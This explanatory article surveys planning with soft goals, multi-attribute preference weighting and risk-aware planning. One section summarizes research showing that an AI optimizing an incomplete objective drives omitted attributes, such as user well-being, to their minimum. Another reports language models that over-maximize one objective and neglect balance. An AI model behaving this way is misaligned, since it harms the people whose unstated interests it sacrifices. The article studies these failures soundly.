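NASA regularly has more goals than it can meet. Telescopes such as Hubble receive far more requests than they can carry out, and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks that interest geologists. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) explains that existing planners were little help because most of them took a single joint goal and reported failure unless they could achieve all of it. Such a planner would leave the rover idle, even though it could visit any one of its targets, or one particular pair of them.

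In oversubscription planning, each goal has a value, and the planner looks for the most valuable set of goals that it can achieve within a budget b:

maximize the sum of u(g) over the goals g that plan π meets, subject to c(π) ≤ b

Here u(g) is the value of goal g and c(π) is the cost of plan π. Planning researchers call these soft goals, because a plan may leave them unmet and lose their value. How a designer sets the values is a separate problem, so we take them as given for now.

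The rover's options are few enough to list. The last column shows what they would cost if C were close to A, so that visiting C after A cost only 2 units.

| Targets | Value | Cost | Cost if C is near A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| A and C | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| B and C | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 23 | 18 | 15 |

With the original costs, the best choice is B and C, for a total of 13. According to Smith, most systems in practice used a simpler method, taking the goals in order of priority and keeping each one that still fitted. That method selects A, which leaves 2 units, too few for any other goal, so the total is 10. It would be right if A mattered more than B and C combined, and its advantage is that the designer only needs to rank the goals.

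Smith found this method reasonable for some Earth-observing satellites, because the resources an observation needs hardly depend on what the satellite observed before. The resources a rover needs do depend on where it has just been. If C is near A, the rover can visit both using exactly 10 units and earn 16. But a planner that estimated the resources for each target from the starting point would still estimate 13 units for A and C, so it would choose B and C.

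Smith gives a similar example in which a rover has 8 units of energy. Driving to the first rock takes 4 units, sampling it takes 3, and photographing it takes 1. Driving to a second rock takes 4 units from the start or 2 from the first rock, and photographing it takes 1. The rover can sample and photograph the first rock (4 + 3 + 1 = 8), or photograph both rocks (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8). But if each goal is estimated separately, the sample uses 7 units and each picture uses 5, so the rover seems able to achieve only one of the three.

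Smith treats the choice as an orienteering problem, a relative of the traveling salesman problem. A salesman with a fixed amount of gas tries to collect as much prize money as possible from cities that each offer a prize. For the rover, the roads are the paths between rocks. Each experiment is an extra city connected to its rock. The prize there is the experiment's scientific value, and the length of the road to it is the energy the experiment needs. The road back to the rock has length zero.

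The solution suggests which rocks to visit, in what order, and which experiments to do. An ordinary planner then uses this as advice, because the map leaves out some details. For example, two experiments at the same rock may be able to share one deployment of the rover's arm, and some experiments are possible only at certain times. If an instrument takes a lot of energy to warm up, the map can also include its state, with one copy of each location for "instrument on" and one for "instrument off". Each addition multiplies the size of the map, so Smith includes only conditions that strongly affect the resources needed for other goals.

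In preliminary tests with 10 to 100 randomly placed rocks, this advice typically led to plans worth 10 to 30 percent more than greedy ones. The gain was largest when the valuable rocks were far apart. Greedy methods did reasonably well when many goals were nearby, and they did as well as the advised plans when the rover had plenty of energy.

### Subtracting cost from value

A budget treats every unit of energy below the limit as free. The alternative is net-benefit planning, which has no fixed limit and counts cost against value:

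net benefit of π = (sum of u(g) over the goals that π meets) − c(π)

*Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) explains that oversubscription planning emphasizes goals that the agent can't all achieve, whereas partial satisfaction planning, its name for the wider approach, also covers goals that the agent could achieve but that aren't worth the cost.

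Suppose that the rover has no energy limit and that a unit of value is worth a unit of energy. All three targets are then worth visiting, for a net benefit of 23 − 18 = 5. If the designer halves the values to 5, 3.5 and 3, every target takes more energy than it is worth, and the rover should stay where it is. With an energy limit of 10, B and C would still be the best choice after the values were halved.

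*In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) distinguishes net-benefit planning, which assumes that cost and value are comparable, from oversubscription planning, which doesn't. A designer who doesn't know how much energy a photograph is worth can therefore still use an energy budget, provided that leftover energy has no other use.

In both versions, a planner could first choose a set of goals and then look for a plan that achieves them. Benton and colleagues point out that this can fail badly. In their example, a truck carries three packages, but four places each need one. If the planner commits to all four deliveries, it will find no plan. Their own planner considers different sets of goals as it searches. When all the goals are soft, every plan is valid, even doing nothing, so the planner can stop at any time and return the best plan it has found.

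### Turning soft goals back into ordinary ones

Researchers built special planners for soft goals, but Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that net-benefit problems don't require them. Any planner that can minimize the cost of reaching a goal can solve these problems once the designer has rewritten them.

The rewritten problem has an extra stage after the normal actions. In that stage, the planner must deal with every soft goal in one of two ways. It can "collect" the goal, which is free but possible only if the goal has been met, or "forgo" it, which is possible only if the goal hasn't been met and costs as much as the goal is worth. Having dealt with every soft goal is now a compulsory goal. The total cost is therefore

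c(π) + (sum of u(g) over the goals that π misses) = (sum of u(g) over all goals) − (net benefit of π)

The total utility of all the goals is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan in the rewritten problem has the highest net benefit in the original. For the rover, visiting B and C costs 20, made up of 10 for the visits and a penalty of 10 for forgoing A. Visiting all three costs 18, with no penalty. The difference of 2 matches the difference in net benefit, which is 3 for the first plan and 5 for the second.

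Keyder and Geffner tried this on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The best specialized planner had solved 71 of 180 problems optimally, and an ordinary planner solved 78 of the rewritten versions. Among planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan, an ordinary one called LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, in almost nine-tenths of 110 problems. The best specialized planner did so in 34 of them.

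Benton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion because their planner did better when it handled soft goals directly than a version of it did on rewritten problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute this to poor cost estimates, which led the planner to forgo every soft goal, and to an inefficiency in the older rewriting. That rewriting let the planner collect and forgo goals in any order, which created many equivalent plans to search through. Keyder and Geffner prevented this by fixing the order. If they are right, rewriting the problem works well only with a planner that handles costs well.

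Aghighi and Jonsson (2014), in *Oversubscription Planning*, also removed the costs. They added a counter to the problem, a binary number represented by ordinary yes-or-no facts. The counter starts at the total value of all the goals, each action lowers it by its cost, and each goal met at the end raises it by its value. To find out whether the rover can achieve a net benefit of 3, the planner starts the counter at 23 and has the ordinary goal of bringing it to 26. Visiting B and C brings it to exactly 26, since 23 − 10 + 13 = 26. If a plan takes the counter higher, extra actions let the planner count down to 26. Aghighi and Jonsson did not test how well this works in practice.

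These results are a good argument for continuing to state the planner's problem in terms of goals. The designer still has to assign each goal a value, though, because the numbers 10, 7 and 6 remain in the rewritten problem as charges or as steps of a counter.

### How hard the choice is

Choosing among goals adds less difficulty than one might expect. Ordinary planning, partial satisfaction and net benefit are all PSPACE-complete in general, which makes them at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Aghighi and Jonsson also studied many restricted kinds of planning problem and found only a few in which planning for a fixed goal was easy but choosing among goals was NP-complete.

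Choosing goals under a budget can be harder than maximizing net benefit. Katz and Mirkis consider completely independent goals, where each has its own action and none affects the others. To maximize net benefit, the planner takes every goal that is worth more than it costs. Under a budget, spending on one goal leaves less for the rest, so the choice becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is still manageable when the budget is a small whole number. With a budget of 10, for example, the planner can work out the best value for every budget from 0 to 10, adding one goal at a time.

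An agent may also have to drop goals after planning is finished, for example because someone cuts the budget. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, look for the most valuable plan that remains after deleting actions from an existing one, without adding or reordering any. This suits space operations, where controllers may prefer to skip a task rather than send a sequence of commands that nobody has checked.

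The problem is still NP-complete, but Del Toro and colleagues solved it with integer programming, a standard method for optimizing whole-number choices. They took 266 plans, some with more than 3,000 actions, and cut the budget to 25, 50 or 75 percent of each plan's cost. Their improved method found the best reduction for all 266 at every budget within a 30-minute limit. A leading oversubscription planner solved 154 to 169 of them, depending on the budget.

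Keeping the old order can lower the total utility. Suppose the rover planned to visit C, then B, then A, and its budget falls to 10. By deleting actions, it can keep C and B, for a utility of 13. It can't get the 16 available when C is near A, because it would have to visit A first.

### What values for whole goals leave out

In all these methods, the agent gets a goal's full value or nothing. But if each of the rover's targets is a field of rocks, examining half of a field may well be worth something. Suppose that value and cost both rise in proportion to the share of a target examined. With the original costs, the best plan is to examine all of B and five-eighths of A, which has a cost of 5 + 5 = 10 and a value of 7 + 6.25 = 13.25. No choice of whole targets does as well. A designer can get closer by splitting each target into smaller goals with their own values, but this requires deciding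 how much each part is worth.

Adding up values also assumes that a goal is worth the same whatever else the agent achieves. If B and C are the same type of rock, geologists may learn little from the second sample. If the two together are worth 9 instead of 13, the rover should visit A alone, for 10. Goals can also be worth more together than separately. If B and C are two viewpoints for a single stereo image, each might be worth 1 alone but the pair 13, and a rover that took the most valuable single target first would go to A and miss the better pair. Such pairs are also riskier when either visit might fail.

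Keyder and Geffner's method can handle both cases because it allows values for combinations of goals. For the similar rocks, the designer keeps the values of 7 and 6 and adds a penalty of 4 for meeting both goals. The method rewrites this penalty as a reward of 4 for not meeting both, which it can treat like any other soft goal. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extends the approach to preferences about what happens while the plan is carried out. But the designer has to know which combinations need their own value, and ten goals already have 45 pairs.

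## Setting the trade-offs between objectives

Putting a value on each whole goal stops being enough when objectives come in degrees. Someone looking for an apartment wants a low rent, a short commute and shops nearby, and every apartment offers more or less of each. Suppose a program searches on this person's behalf and finds four apartments, with no uncertainty about any of them:

| Apartment | Monthly rent | Commute | Distance to shops |
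|---|---|---|---|
| A | €700 | 14 km | 400 m |
| B | €900 | 9 km | 300 m |
| C | €1,300 | 5 km | 200 m |
| D | €950 | 10 km | 300 m |

### Dominance, priorities and thresholds

The program can discard D without knowing how much the person cares about rent compared with commuting, because B is cheaper, closer to work and just as close to the shops. B Pareto-dominates D, which means that one option is at least as good as the other in every attribute and better in at least one. Discarding dominated options assumes that less rent and shorter distances are always better, and that the table includes everything the person cares about. If D has a garden that the table leaves out, discarding it may be a mistake. It may also be a mistake if someone else could rent B first, because D might still be better than A or C.

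Dominance rarely leaves a single option, especially with many attributes. Among 100 options with random, unrelated scores, about 5 are undominated on average with two attributes, 14 with three and 44 with five.

Strict priorities always produce a ranking. In a lexicographic order, the program compares rents first and compares commutes only if the rents are equal. It would choose A, even if another apartment cost €701 and was 5 km from work. Under this rule, no improvement in a lower attribute can make up for any loss in a higher one, which people rarely mean when they call something their top priority. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of someone whose most important goal in choosing a job is a high salary, but who still wouldn't take a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more and was otherwise worse.

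Treating small differences in rent as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose rents within €50 of each other count as equal, and three apartments cost €700, €740 and €780, with commutes of 15, 10 and 5 km. The second beats the first because its commute is shorter, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it is €80 cheaper.

With minimum thresholds, the program rejects every apartment that costs more than €1,000 or is more than 10 km from work. Thresholds suit legal limits and physical necessities. For example, no discount makes up for a flight of stairs if the tenant uses a wheelchair. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) defines safety for AI agents in economic settings as pursuing an objective without violating regulatory, informational, fairness or data-use constraints, however much money a violation would make.

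Thresholds work poorly when the preference behind them is a matter of degree. A 10 km limit would rule out an apartment 10.1 km away for €600, though the person might love it. Like Simon's aspiration levels, the limits may also leave several options or none. If the program looks for the cheapest apartment within 10 km, it ignores how much shorter than 10 km a commute is, so it will often choose an apartment close to the limit.

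The remaining approach is to set rates of exchange, such as how much extra rent the person would pay to live a kilometer closer to work. This lets the program weigh a large gain in one attribute against a small loss in another. It requires more information than the other rules, and it assumes that enough of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. A designer can also apply thresholds to the necessities first, then use rates of exchange for everything else.

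### When the program can add up scores

The simplest way to use rates of exchange is to score each attribute separately and add the scores:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, vᵢ turns that level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The formula is an additive value function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when using one is justified in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on the subject.

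The main condition is preferential independence. Haddawy and Hanks, following Keeney and Raiffa, define a set of attributes as preferentially independent of the rest if preferences among its levels don't depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. For example, someone's preferences about fuel consumption might not depend on the time of day a vehicle uses the fuel.

An additive value function requires every group of attributes to pass this test, as well as each single attribute. Suppose the apartments also differ in whether they have a parking space. The person always prefers a lower rent, a shorter commute and a parking space, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the others. But with a parking space the person would drive to work, and would pay only €50 a month more to live 5 km closer. Without one the person would cycle, and would pay €200 more. Because the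 trade-off between rent and commute depends on parking, rent and commute as a pair are not preferentially independent of it, and no additive value function can represent these preferences.

Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest. Keeney and Raiffa show that, with three or more attributes, this condition is enough for an additive value function to exist. The result also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, that every attribute matters, and that the attributes vary smoothly enough for a change in one to offset a change in another exactly. The designer only has to test the pairs that include one chosen attribute, such as rent, instead of every subset.

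With only two attributes, mutual preferential independence means that each one is independent of the other, which is too weak. Keeney and Raiffa add a condition on trade-offs. Suppose someone paying €1,000 in rent would pay up to €100 more to cut the commute from 15 km to 12, and the same to cut it from 8 km to 6. The two cuts are worth the same at that rent, and the condition requires them to be worth the same at any other rent. If this person would pay up to €150 more for the first cut when the rent is €700, the second cut must also be worth €150.

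Pöyhönen writes that preferential independence often fails in practice and that analysts mostly don't check for it. When it fails, the designer may be able to choose better attributes. If parking matters only because it shortens the trip to work, replacing distance and parking with travel time could solve the problem. Choices between lotteries require stronger conditions, such as utility independence.

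### Finding the weights

A weight measures how much it matters to move an attribute from its worst level to its best. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) describe how to find weights by asking about these changes in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. They apply the method to apartments with rents from €600 to €1,500, commutes from 5 to 15 km, and shops 100 to 500 m away.

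The analyst needs a scoring function for each attribute. For rent, the analyst can ask the person which level r splits the range into two equally valuable halves, so that a drop from €1,500 to r would justify the same increase in commuting distance as a drop from r to €600. If the answer is €1,050, the midpoint, and questions about each half give the same pattern, every euro counts equally. We will assume the same for every meter and kilometer.

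The person then imagines an apartment with the worst level of every attribute: a rent of €1,500, 15 km from work and 500 m from the shops. They choose the one attribute they would most want to change to its best level. Suppose they choose rent, which makes it the most important attribute over these ranges.

To find the weight of the commute, the analyst asks how low the rent would have to fall to be as good as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km. If the person answers €1,050, the whole commute swing is worth half of the rent swing, so the commute has half the weight of rent. If the whole swing in distance to the shops is worth a fall in rent to €1,410, the distance has a tenth of the weight of rent. The weights must add up to 1, so they are 0.625 for rent, 0.3125 for the commute and 0.0625 for the shops.

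With these weights, B scores 0.64, A 0.60 and C 0.50. The same answers put a price of €45 a month on each kilometer of commuting and €22.50 on each 100 m to the shops, and these prices are easier to check than the weights.

Now suppose the program searches only for rents between €700 and €1,300, and the designer rescales the rent scores to match. The full rent swing is now €600, but the commute swing is still worth €450, so the commute's weight should rise from half of rent's to three-quarters. If the designer keeps the old weights, a kilometer is worth only €30, and the program chooses A over B although the person's preferences haven't changed. So "rent is twice as important as the commute" has a clear meaning only if the range of each is specified.

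When the person's answers are rough, the designer can check how much the weights would have to change to alter the choice. With the price of distance to the shops held constant, B is the best apartment as long as a kilometer of commuting is worth between about €36 and €94, so an error of €5 in the estimate of €45 would not change the choice.

### How people misjudge weights

People tend to adjust their weights too little when the range changes. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and compared the change in people's weights with the change that the theory requires. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. The average was 0.34, according to Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009).

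The weights people give depend heavily on how the analyst asks for them. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). When people rated importance directly, their weights didn't respond to the range of each attribute. The weights responded more when people compared swings or made explicit trade-offs, though still less than the theory requires. Monat gives Fischer's index of range sensitivity as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swings and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs.

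One explanation is that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise their weights when the available options change slightly. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, reached this view after two experiments. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.

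Monat illustrates this problem with a choice of three cars. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and 0 for everything else, for a total of 7. The most expensive car is the best in every other respect, but its total is only 3. To save $200, the buyer ends up with the car that is worst in everything except price.

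If the buyer adjusted fully for the narrow price range, the weight of price would fall to 0.18 and the most expensive car would win easily. If the buyer adjusted only as much as Fischer's participants did when comparing swings, the weight would be 0.51 and the cheapest car would still win by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat therefore recommends fixing each scale by the best and worst values the person can imagine or has experienced, so that a $200 difference changes the score only slightly. The weights then don't need adjusting every time the options change, but they still depend on the range, which the person has to choose to match their idea of importance.

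Weights also change when the analyst describes part of the decision in more detail. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People put significantly more weight on the objectives with more attributes. For example, dividing "commute" into distance, traffic and crowding might increase its total weight even though the trip is the same. The effect occurred with several methods but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgments of whole options.

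Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that these conclusions rest on group averages, which tend toward equal weights and may not describe any individual. Pöyhönen gives an example in which the average weight of an objective was about one-half when people weighted it as a whole, and 0.64 when they weighted its four attributes. One member's weight barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79. Individuals also show the bias, but less uniformly than the averages suggest. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports that splitting an attribute can raise or lower its weight.

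Pöyhönen traces much of this to people using numbers mainly to show the order of importance. In one method, they give the least important attribute 10 points and work upward, and someone might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. In another, they give the most important attribute 100 points and work downward, and the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets half of the total weight in the first case and 29 percent in the second. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* found a pattern among employees of an electric utility that fits a related explanation, that people start from initial weights and adjust them too little.

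Even the trade-off method depends on how the analyst sets up the questions. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weight rent, commute and distance to shops, either by adjusting their most important attribute to match each of the others or by adjusting the others to match their least important one. These were the average weights:

| Attribute | Adjusting the most important | Adjusting the others |
|---|---|---|
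| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues think people start at the worst level and don't move far enough from it. In the earlier example, the person might stop at a rent of €1,100 when the accurate answer is €1,050, which would make the commute seem less valuable. Asking both kinds of question and choosing the best-fitting weights gave intermediate weights for the most important and middle attributes. The least important attribute did not get an intermediate weight, because with three attributes the calculation always gives it the weight in the right-hand column. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment shows that the methods disagree but not which is most accurate.

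These biases are a good reason to convert weights back into prices and ask whether the person would accept them. Pöyhönen also describes "preference programming", in which people give a range for each weight and narrow it only until one option is clearly best.

### What weighted sums can't do

Good weights don't help if the scores themselves are too simple. Suppose an agent has two objectives and three options, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are

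10w, 4 and 10(1 − w)

At least one of the extreme options scores 5 or more whatever the weights, so the agent never chooses the middle option. Yet no option dominates the middle one, and someone who needs a reasonable amount of both objectives would choose it. Changing the weights only makes the agent switch from one extreme to the other, at w = 0.5.

Adding square roots solves the problem:

√10 + 0 ≈ 3.16, √4 + √4 = 4 and 0 + √10 ≈ 3.16

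This value function is still additive, but each further point adds less than the one before. A weighted sum gives the tenth point the same value as the first. That works when the objectives are really the same thing, such as income from two sources, but not when one is food and the other is water.

If the middle option scored (6, 6), a weighted sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the problem arises in concave regions of the Pareto front, the boundary formed by the undominated options. The point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes, while (6, 6) lies above it.

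### When the designer leaves something out

A more basic error is to omit an attribute. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) summarize decades of evidence that people evaluating options tend to focus on what is most prominent and miss other relevant considerations.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent optimizes such an incomplete objective. In its model, a person cares about L attributes, but a robot's objective includes only J of them (J < L). More of every attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its own objective, which is its only connection to what the person wants.

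One example is a system that recommends content online. Utility is the sum of four things the person cares about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult.

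Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Total utility is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, total utility rises until it reaches 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Total utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

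Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. They also prove that the damage can be unlimited exactly when, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Under this condition, fully optimizing any incomplete objective can bring utility down to any given level or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, raising any attribute by one unit always takes at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows.

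The result depends on these assumptions, so an omitted attribute may be harmless if it doesn't compete with the others for resources, if it can't fall very far, or if the agent stops early. In the apartment search, leaving out the color of the front door probably does no harm, but leaving out noise could matter a lot. Quiet apartments tend to cost more, so a program that minimizes rent would favor noisy ones.

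Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two fixes. If the robot keeps all the omitted attributes constant, every gain in its objective is a real gain. But this is hard to do when nobody has listed what the robot must not change. The person could instead update the objective regularly, always including the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources. In the example, the objective should include revenue and engagement until all four attributes are equal, and then the person should stop the system.

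Regular updates guarantee an improvement only if the robot changes things slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't waste resources. If the robot could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The person can reach the best possible state by combining the two repairs. At each step, the objective includes the attributes with the highest and lowest benefit per unit of resources, and the robot keeps the rest constant.

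### Language models with several objectives

An agent can also neglect an objective that the designer has included. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could balance several objectives over 100 steps. They ran each of four simple tasks ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At every step, the models received a separate reward for each objective and the history of their actions and results.

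When a model had to keep one quantity close to a target, it mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one of them far past its target, although this reduced their rewards. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well for about 40 steps and then began adding too much to one of them, which ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another run, the model kept increasing the amount it added, from 20 units to 25, 30 and eventually 325, and the quantity ended 10,978 units above the target.

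Another task had two objectives with diminishing returns, and the model could distribute up to 10 units between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it gave everything to one objective. The totals started at 110 and 120 and ended at 1,076 and 154. This earned about 254 points under the task's logarithmic reward, whereas splitting the units to finish with equal totals would have earned about 337. The task also penalized imbalance separately. Explicitly telling the models to balance the objectives helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

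In the remaining task, the models harvested a resource that regrew faster when more of it was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may copy their own recent actions and lose track of the instructions, or fall back on maximizing when they are unsure. The models' training may also have combined objectives in a weighted sum, which often favors extremes, as with (10, 0) and (0, 10). Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training with diminishing returns but haven't tested it. They don't report how often the failures occurred, and both models are far weaker than current ones, so the study shows this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is today.

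*SimulCost* (2026) describes a related difficulty in balancing quality against the amount of computation used. Language models had to choose settings for physics simulations, knowing that every attempt added to the total computation. Some found an adequate solution early but kept searching for the best one. Others accepted the first solution that met the accuracy test and missed ones that needed less computation.

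### Values that may not be comparable

So far we have assumed that a person can always say which of two outcomes is better, or that they are equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that designers make the same assumption when they train an agent with a scalar reward, a single number for how well the agent is doing. If happiness and justice are incomparable, for example, no such reward can represent a goal that involves both.

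The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both use small improvements to argue that two options can be unequal without either being better. Suppose someone can't decide between an apartment near family in a village and one near the theaters in a city. If the two were exactly equally good, taking €10 off the village rent would make that apartment the better choice. But the person may be just as undecided as before, so it seems that neither apartment is better and they aren't equal either. Raz calls such options incommensurable. Chang thinks they can still be comparable, and calls them "on a par".

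One reply is that the person does have a preference but doesn't know it yet, and might discover it by spending a week in each place. Another is that "better" is vague, like "tall", so there is no sharp point at which one apartment overtakes the other. Chang herself argues, as Abel and colleagues note, that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball in general, only in some respect such as length or mass. A designer who specifies what the choice is for may therefore be able to compare some options that seemed incomparable.

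An agent can also work with an incomplete ranking. Suppose the apartment hunter won't name a single price for a kilometer of commuting but is sure it lies between €20 and €60. The program can rank one apartment above another only if it is better at every price in that range. A and B both beat C, but A is better than B at €20 and worse at €60, so the program leaves A and B unranked. Taking €10 off A's rent doesn't change this, just as in the argument from small improvements. The program can show both apartments to the person and let them choose.

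Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that linear weights can't produce some good compromises and that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic order.

Neither objection rules out single numbers in general. The sum of square roots is a single number, and it selects the compromise at (4, 4). A numerical score fails to represent a lexicographic order only when the attributes vary continuously. If rents are in whole euros and commutes in whole kilometers up to 15, a program can follow the order by multiplying the rent by 100, adding the commute and choosing the lowest total. Incomparability is the more serious problem, because any single number ranks every pair of options.

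Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument, which holds even if all values are comparable. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can use multi-policy learning, which means learning policies for many different trade-offs at once. If the person starts working from home and the commute matters less, this agent can switch almost immediately to a policy it has already learned, while an agent that has received only the combined reward has no basis for adapting.

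The agent can then offer a person a set of undominated policies to choose from, so nobody has to state weights in advance. The designer has to choose the search method carefully, because running an ordinary learning algorithm repeatedly with different linear weights would never find a policy that scores (4, 4) when other policies score (10, 0) and (0, 10). With many objectives, the set may also be too large for anyone to examine properly. People can also choose badly even from concrete options, as many did when planning a family's day in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues.

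Leaving the choice to a person is easiest when it comes up rarely, as when choosing an apartment. The owner of a delivery robot can't approve a route for every parcel, but could instead choose between a policy that delivers quickly and one that saves the battery, and switch policies when the office gets busy.

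## Comparing plans that may fail

An apartment search is simple in that the result of choosing each apartment is known in advance. But most agents have to choose between plans that might not work. An agent that has just a goal can compare such plans only by their chance of success.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi that has to get a passenger to the airport in time for a flight. Leaving 90 minutes before departure gives the passenger a 97 percent chance of catching it. Leaving three hours before raises that chance, and leaving 24 hours before makes success almost certain. A taxi that maximized its chance of success would therefore leave a day early, and the passenger would have to wait overnight at the airport. Russell and Norvig conclude that the taxi also needs preferences between outcomes that take into account how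 long the passenger waits, and that it should combine these preferences with the probabilities by maximizing expected utility.

The advice can be unreasonable even when the wait is shorter. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes someone who is at home at 11 a.m. and has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving immediately gives a 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time, and leaving two hours later gives 99.8 percent. Over a thousand trips, leaving immediately would take up 2,000 more hours and prevent one missed flight, so it is worthwhile only for someone who would give up that much time to avoid missing a flight.

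Planning researchers have proposed several ways to weigh reliability against cost. We will compare them using two plans:

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 100 |
| B | 95% | 10 |

The agent pays the cost whether or not the plan succeeds.

### Why expected cost can be undefined

The usual way to plan under uncertainty is to minimize the expected total cost of reaching the goal:

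J(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …]

Here cₜ is the cost of the action that policy π selects at step t, and the costs stop only when the agent reaches the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) explains why this formula fails when the agent might enter a dead end, a state from which it can never reach the goal. The costs then accumulate forever, so their total is infinite. Even a one-in-a-million chance of this makes the expected cost infinite.

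The formula still works if the agent can avoid dead ends, but it rules out any plan that risks one. In a building with staircases, only routes that never go near the stairs have a finite expected cost, so a robot would take a ten-hour detour to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of falling.

If every policy might lead to a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and the formula gives no reason to choose one over another. Plans A and B have finite costs only because we assumed that the agent stops incurring costs when it fails.

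### Putting probability first

The simplest solution, called the MAXPROB criterion, is to ignore costs and choose the policy π with the highest probability P(π) of reaching the goal. It selects plan A, and would do so even if A cost a million. It also treats equally reliable policies as equally good, so an agent might take needless steps before completing an easy task.

The dual criterion uses cost to break ties. Policy π is better than policy π′ if

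P(π) > P(π′), or P(π) = P(π′) and C(π) < C(π′)

where C(π) is the average cost of the runs that reach the goal. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, propose a version that also counts the cost of failed runs. To see the difference, suppose two policies both succeed 90 percent of the time. One costs 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the other costs 12 and 5. The dual criterion selects the policy that costs 10 when it succeeds. Counting failures, its average cost is 19 and the other policy's is only 11.3, so Trevizan and colleagues' version selects the other one.

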